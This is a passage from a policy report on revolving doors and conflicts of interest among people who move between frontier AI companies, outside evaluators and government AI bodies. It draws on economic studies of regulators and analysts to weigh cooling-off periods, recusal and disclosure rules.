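A researcher could compare what former company staff at METR and Apollo say about liability, licences and a halt with what former company staff say at organisations that need no access, allowing for when they left and how senior they were. Both groups have the same kind of career behind them, so a large gap would point to dependence on access as the problem. No one seems to have made this comparison yet.

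Even the strictest former employees mostly want action on catastrophic risks, and very few have taken up AI Now's concerns about surveillance or automated hiring. Meredith Whittaker is a partial exception. She co-founded AI Now while working at Google, helped organise staff protests there, and left in 2019 after more than a decade. This report doesn't count her as an alumna of a frontier company because she wasn't at DeepMind or Google Brain, but her long service at Google evidently didn't stop her from criticising its power.

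### The Washington networks

Critics in Washington make the stronger claim that wealthy donors with investments in AI have used fellowships and secondments to place sympathetic staff, paid by outside organisations, in government policy roles.

*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) bases its account on records released under freedom of information law. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. He brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month.

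CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Open Philanthropy's main funders were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan helped design restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place.

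In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to several federal agencies about AI fellows hired under the same law. He said there were "reasonable concerns" that the fellows were serving their organisations' funders instead of the public, and he accused large AI companies of using them to pursue an anti-competitive agenda from inside the government.

Buchanan told the newspaper he had broken no law or ethics rule, and that his only bosses had been the president and senior White House officials. He said he had spent his career trying to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He also said Congress had passed the law to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked RAND, which Matheny now runs, for his response but did not report one. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth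 about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

In October 2023, Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing attention away from present harms and favoured licences that would protect leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that its fellows work for the offices that host them.

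The complaint about present harms matches what AI Now's supporters would say about METR. But critics of outside bodies suspect company influence because the bodies' norms contain no licences, while critics of the Washington fellows suspect it because the fellows supposedly wanted licences. Both could be right about different people, but if either position on licences counts as a sign of company influence, those positions are little help in detecting it.

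The Examiner's article concedes that ties to CSET do not mean its donors dictated anyone's views, and that donors often support people who already agree with them. It also mentions no job at a frontier company for Matheny or Buchanan before they entered the White House, so the influence it alleges would have come through philanthropic money rather than shared careers. The timing doesn't suggest that Anthropic was behind the chip restrictions either, since the company was only a few months old when Matheny started at the White House and wrote its letter about four years later. It is more likely that Anthropic came to support a policy Buchanan already believed in than that it persuaded him to design it.

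## What have other industries learned about revolving doors, and which rules could work here?

Critics of Christiano and Buchanan worried that past employers and funders had influenced their views, whereas economists who study revolving doors have mostly worried about the next job. An official who hopes to work for a bank in two years may treat banks differently now, and researchers can check for this in records of the fines, ratings and permits that officials issue. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety, where there are few people and many of the records are private. The best substitute is evidence from finance and patents, which gives some support to both sides.

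### What a future job might do to an official

The oldest hypothesis is that officials are lenient with firms that might hire them. Economists call this "rent seeking" or a quid pro quo, though it doesn't require a bargain, because an official might just avoid annoying people she would like to work with.

A second hypothesis predicts nearly the opposite. If firms want to hire capable people, ambitious officials will work harder to demonstrate their ability. For example, a lawyer who wins large penalties from banks shows her skill to firms that defend banks. On this view, an agency can gain from letting its staff leave for industry, even if it keeps losing its best people.

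According to the third hypothesis, sometimes called "regulatory schooling", officials make rules complicated because firms will then pay more to hire someone who understands them. Such officials might be strict and hard-working, but the public would still be worse off.

| Hypothesis | Treatment of the future employer | Treatment of other firms | When firms most want to hire officials |
|---|---|---|---|
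| Going easy | Softer, especially just before the move | Unchanged, or softer towards other possible employers | After lenient decisions |
| Displaying skill | No softer | Tougher or more accurate | After good work that outsiders can see |
| Making rules complex | No softer | More intricate rules | When rules multiply or enforcement intensifies |

A researcher who knows where an official went next can fairly easily detect leniency towards that firm. The other two hypotheses are harder to tell apart, because both predict energetic officials whom firms are keen to hire. To distinguish the two hypotheses, a researcher would have to show that the rules grew longer without working any better.

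### Lawyers, analysts and patent examiners

Moves from government to business are common in the United States. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* covers 12,869 firms between 2000 and 2018 and reports that half of them had at least one former federal official in a top post.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, loses many trial lawyers to private law firms, including firms that defend companies against it. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Of these lawyers, 31% later joined private law firms. The researchers judged toughness by the damages collected, whether the SEC also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged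 the chief executive personally.

SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher enforcers than their colleagues. When the later firm was at the 75th percentile of the researchers' scale of specialisation rather than the middle, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely. This fits the idea that lawyers enforce the rules firmly to show future employers their skill. But on some measures enforcement was weaker if these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or later joined firms with many former SEC staff.

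The study has an important gap because the SEC doesn't release data on the targets it investigates and drops. If a lawyer did a firm a favour by recommending no case at all, the study would not have captured it. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*, examined how the researchers had measured career incentives. These are difficult to measure because the data show the job a lawyer took, not the ones she hoped for. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still called the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

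Credit-rating analysts are closer to AI evaluators. They work for private agencies, judge how risky a bank's securities are, and sometimes go to work for the bank. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 analysts at Moody's who had issued 24,406 ratings between 2000 and 2009. A separate team at Moody's adjusted ratings later, so she could measure each analyst's accuracy. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products were 78% more likely to be hired by a prestigious investment bank, a difference of 5.5 percentage points.

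Good analysts might get good jobs anyway, so Kempf looked for changes in job prospects that had nothing to do with the analyst, such as a surge in hiring by banks. Accuracy improved by 38% to 44% for each standard deviation rise in the chance of being hired, apparently because the prospect of leaving made analysts work harder.

Kempf also found signs that analysts favoured banks that might hire them. Being optimistic about a bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of getting a job there, but not elsewhere. According to the economics site ProMarket, analysts became less accurate about their future employers' securities in their last year at Moody's.

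In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of benchmark agencies. A rating that rose relative to the benchmark before an analyst changed jobs would suggest a favour. They found that analysts inflated ratings of their future employers before moving, but found no evidence that the analysts inflated ratings of other firms.

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, some of whom leave for the law firms that file applications. According to the British patent firm Boult, the sample covered over a million applications and more than 10,000 examiners, about 1,000 of whom had left for law firms. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. The effect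 was strongest when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions, as Tabakovic and Wollmann would expect if examiners were thinking about jobs. The resulting patents made broader claims, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests lower quality.

Examiners also favoured other firms near their eventual employer. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers explain that people choose jobs partly by location, so an examiner who wants to live in a particular city has reason to please several firms there.

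Two studies of banking fit the leniency hypothesis less well. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used online CVs to trace the careers of more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense, but if banks were rewarding leniency, they should have hired more when enforcement was slack. The researchers preferred the complexity hypothesis, though banks under pressure might also hire regulators simply for their skills.

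*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that measures of financial firms' risk tended to fall after the firms hired someone from a regulator. This makes more sense if the firms wanted knowledge of how to manage risk than if they wanted protection from their supervisors, although a firm that had already decided to be more careful might also be more likely to hire from a regulator.

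### Where the studies conflict

deHaan and Kempf found that the prospect of a job can raise the general standard of work, while Cornaggia and Tabakovic found that it distorts decisions about particular firms. Both can be true of the same person. Kempf's analysts seem to have been more careful overall and a little too kind to the bank they were about to join.

The findings on SEC lawyers and patent examiners are harder to reconcile, because both groups leave for law firms. Visibility may explain the difference. An SEC lawyer files her cases in court, against opponents who will remember how well she did. An examiner makes many small decisions that few people reread, and each patent she grants pleases the firm that asked for it. If this is right, publishing evaluators' work should strengthen their incentive to do it well.

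All this evidence concerns people leaving oversight jobs. There is much less research on people who moved the other way, like the former AI company staff at METR or UK AISI. In a smaller set of 195 observations, deHaan and colleagues compared SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms with the rest and found no systematic difference in how their cases ended. The paper also cites two older studies of American broadcasting regulators, which found that those with industry experience were more supportive of the industry. But the regulators were political appointees, and their party loyalties may explain the result.

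### How closely does AI resemble these cases?

A Moody's analyst who offended one bank could apply to several others, but someone who specialises in testing frontier models has three main companies and a few smaller ones to choose from. The patent result about nearby firms is therefore worrying, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, across the bay from METR in Berkeley. An evaluator at METR might go easy on both companies without knowing which she would eventually join.

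The outside bodies are also too new for this kind of statistical analysis. deHaan and colleagues had 17 years of cases, while METR became a separate organisation only in 2023 and has evaluated about 15 models. If all 15 reports had been slightly too favourable, no statistical test could show that the evaluators' career plans were the reason.

Most outside bodies can't fine a company or refuse it a licence, so their staff have fewer favours to offer. They could still soften their wording, drop a line of enquiry or accept a redaction without objecting. METR already has a reason not to resist redactions too hard, because it needs access, and an evaluator who wanted a job at the company would have a second reason.

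The EU AI Office is the exception because it has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Its staff are therefore more like SEC lawyers, and a reputation for toughness might well get them hired. The complexity hypothesis may also apply to the office, since companies that have to comply with a detailed code will want people who helped write or enforce it. Evaluators could have a milder incentive to favor complexity, because a norm of elaborate safety cases creates work for people who can write and review them. Safety cases may still be a good idea, but this incentive is a reason to ask whether a simpler test would do.

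### What AI policy specialists expect

The most direct evidence about AI comes from interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024 with people from government, research and civil society. None of the interviewees was working at a company that develops general-purpose models. Most did not think that American AI policy had already been captured.

Interviewees described the revolving door as pervasive in Congress, where AI companies hire lobbying firms staffed by former congressional technology advisers. One interviewee recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had joined Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Two others independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral, then lobbied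 for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

The interviewees disagreed about how much this had mattered so far, but several expected it to get worse once there were rules to enforce. One compared AI to the young nuclear energy industry of the 1950s. They thought a revolving door was especially likely because AI policy has few credible leaders who are independent of the industry and wouldn't look for work there after working in government. Another predicted that movement could reach the scale of defence, because a company's survival might depend on how an agency read one line of law. This resembles the complexity hypothesis, but doesn't require anyone to have made the law obscure on purpose.

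Interviewees also worried about evaluators. One noted that AI auditors attend and speak at the same events as people from the industry, which could influence them indirectly. But no interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. They were describing a new field, since UK AISI was about three months old at the time and the American institute had barely started.

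Araujo and colleagues raised a related concern in their 2024 overview of the safety institutes. Close, voluntary relationships with companies give institutes early access to models, but could weaken oversight and make governments less willing to adopt binding rules. One remedy they suggest is to leave regulation to other agencies, so that the institutes can work closely with companies on research and standards. Their discussion isn't about careers, but the separation would also reduce the risk from staff moving to companies, because a researcher who can't punish a company has less to offer it in return for a job. However, the regulator would then need its own technical experts. Araujo and colleagues accept that a single agency doing both jobs might write better-informed rules.

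Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, searching news coverage of large AI events for evidence of corporate influence. They identified 27 patterns of influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News stories can reveal tactics companies use in public, but they are unlikely to reveal that an official softened a report because she wanted a job.

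### What the existing rules require

Governments and professions have five main ways of dealing with these conflicts.

| Rule | What the person must do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Wait before taking certain work on the other side | Advice behind the scenes, if the rule bans only direct contact |
| Recusal | Stay out of decisions about a past or likely future employer | Decisions about that employer's rivals |
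| Sale of shares | Give up any stake in the companies overseen | Friendships and hopes of a job |
| Disclosure | Report past jobs, shares and other interests | Any conflict that nobody acts on |
| Limits on job offers | Report job talks and stop work on that company | Hopes that nobody has put into words |

American federal law uses all of these to some extent. An official commits a crime if she takes part in a matter that affects her own finances or those of a company she is negotiating with for a job, unless she has a waiver or an exemption applies. A scientist at the US centre who starts talking to OpenAI about a job must stop working on tests of its models.

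New US federal officials must normally stay out of specific matters involving their former employer for a year, although their agency can authorise them to take part. The period rises to two years if the employer gave them a special payment of more than $10,000 when they left. An AI company that let a departing researcher keep unvested shares as a goodwill gesture might trigger the longer period. President Biden required his political appointees to stay out of such matters for two years whether or not they had received a payment, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

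Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they personally worked on. Senior officials also may not contact their old agency on someone else's behalf for a year after leaving. Neither rule stops them from taking a new job. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he couldn't represent its clients before the SEC for a year. But POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out that he could still advise his colleagues behind the scenes. Elizabeth Kelly could likewise join Anthropic in the same year that she left the US AI Safety Institute.

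Banking has a stricter rule. If a senior examiner had lead responsibility for one bank for at least two months of her final year, she can't work for that bank for a year after leaving, though she can join any other.

In Britain, the most senior civil servants need approval for any outside job they take within two years of leaving. Others need it only if the job is linked to their official work, for example because they dealt with the new employer. For junior staff, the period is normally one year. The government can impose a waiting period, forbid lobbying or limit what the person works on. In October 2025 it abolished the committee that had vetted the most senior cases and divided the work between the Civil Service Commission and the Prime Minister's ethics adviser.

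Departments decide most other cases themselves, so UK AISI's parent department would normally rule on a researcher's move to OpenAI. It has a reason to be lenient, because some of the institute's recruits see the job as temporary public service and might not come if leaving were difficult. British civil servants must declare relevant business interests and shares, but those who come from a company don't have to wait a fixed period before joining.

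### Rules for evaluators

None of these government rules covers METR, Apollo Research or Redwood, which are private employers. METR refuses money from AI companies and from frontier company staff, but that wouldn't stop one of its researchers from interviewing for a job at Anthropic while assessing the company. Anthropic's condition about shares wouldn't either, though OpenAI's protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods might.

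AVERI, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants outside auditors to examine frontier companies much as accountants examine their books. In January 2026, its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* called for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, cooling-off periods between industry and audit jobs, and standard contracts that prevent the company from shaping the scope of an audit. AVERI's limits on funding differ from METR's. Fortune reported that AVERI had accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier companies, provided they were not executives.

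Under American law, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company for a year if one of the company's top executives recently worked on that audit for the firm. The rule burdens the firm as well as the person who moved. That is tolerable in accounting because companies have dozens of firms to choose from. But if the same rule applied to AI evaluators, OpenAI could disqualify METR for a year by hiring one of its senior staff, and few organisations could take METR's place.

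### A one-year wait, applied to six people

The effect of a cooling-off period depends heavily on whether it bars someone from a job or only from certain work. The table applies the stricter version, a one-year ban on joining any outside safety body, to six people who left frontier companies and later joined METR or a government institute. Beth Barnes isn't included because the gap between her jobs at OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center is unclear.

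| Person | Move | Actual gap | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI to UK AISI's predecessor, 2023 | Under 4 months | At least 8 months |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind to UK AISI, 2024 | About 4 months | About 8 months |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI to the US institute, 2024, after founding a nonprofit | About 3 years | None |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic to the US centre, 2026 | Very short | Almost 12 months |
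| Joe Benton | Anthropic to METR, 2026 | Probably weeks | About 11 months |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind to METR, 2026 | About 3 weeks | About 11 months |

The rule would have delayed five of the six, by about 50 months in total. Irving would have started in December 2024 and missed the Seoul Commitments. Leung could not have become UK AISI's chief technology officer until July 2024, two months after she did. Benton and Engels could not join METR until the late summer of 2027, by which time most of the embedded assessments now under way will probably have finished.

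A compulsory year without work might have deterred some of the people who moved from AI companies to outside safety bodies. A researcher leaving a Californian company can start at a rival the following week, so the wait would make the outside body by far the least attractive option. METR could pay people to wait, but that would cost about $350,000 each at the middle of its advertised salary range.

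A narrower rule would let all six start on time and keep each of them away from their former employer's models for the rest of the year. They could still use most of what they know. Engels, for example, could use his general knowledge of training to assess Anthropic or OpenAI. The main loss would be knowledge of how one company makes decisions, which goes out of date faster than the rest of what they know. METR could keep some of that knowledge by letting Benton explain to colleagues how Anthropic works, within his confidentiality duties, while someone else draws conclusions about the company.

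The same one-year wait would have affected people going the other way. Kelly would have joined Anthropic at least a month later than she did. Korbak was still listed under UK AISI in July 2025, and if that was accurate, he could not have started at OpenAI before July 2026. He would have been new there when METR and Redwood arrived that summer to investigate the Hugging Face attack, which would have made him much less useful to them.

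### Which rules fit?

The case for a general ban on moves in either direction is weak. The only direct comparison on moves into oversight jobs, among SEC lawyers, found no harm from a background in private practice. Kempf's results suggest that banning moves out of these jobs would remove a reason to do good work. She argues that a broad ban would probably reduce analysts' effort more than one covering only the firms they had recently rated.

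The bank examiners' rule is a good model of this narrower kind, and Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank inspectors. Someone who had spent two months or more assessing a company from the inside would have to wait a year before working there, but could join a rival at once. The rule would soon cover METR's six people at Anthropic, and would cover Apollo's team during its four months at OpenAI, but not Transluce's six-week pilot. Assessors would still have an incentive to impress everyone else, but no longer to please the company they were assessing, unless they were willing to wait to join it.

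Given California's stance on non-competes, an evaluator there probably couldn't impose this by contract, so it would need a law. Until there is one, evaluators can require staff to report any job talks immediately and to leave the assessment while the talks continue, as American officials must. This would be a small burden, though it depends on staff being honest about talks that may start informally.

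Shares need a separate rule because, unlike the influence of past employment, a shareholding doesn't fade with time. Selling is the cleanest solution, but OpenAI's shares don't trade on a public market, so a former employee may have to wait for a sale that the company allows. Until then, they should stay out of work on OpenAI. Shares in one company can also create a conflict over another. A former DeepMind researcher with shares in Google's parent company has an indirect stake in Anthropic, because Google is a major investor in it. Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that government ethics offices often lack this kind of knowledge about AI. The paper recommends stronger ethics requirements, and its fuller version also suggests AI training for the officials who review conflicts, and better pay and conditions to make people less eager to leave.

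Disclosure is the least burdensome of the five rules and the one that outside bodies could adopt immediately. Each assessment could list its authors' previous jobs at frontier companies, the dates they left, any shares they still hold and any work they stayed out of. If evaluators also recorded where their staff went next, a researcher could eventually repeat Kempf's study on AI and see whether assessments became more favorable to a company in the year before their authors joined it.
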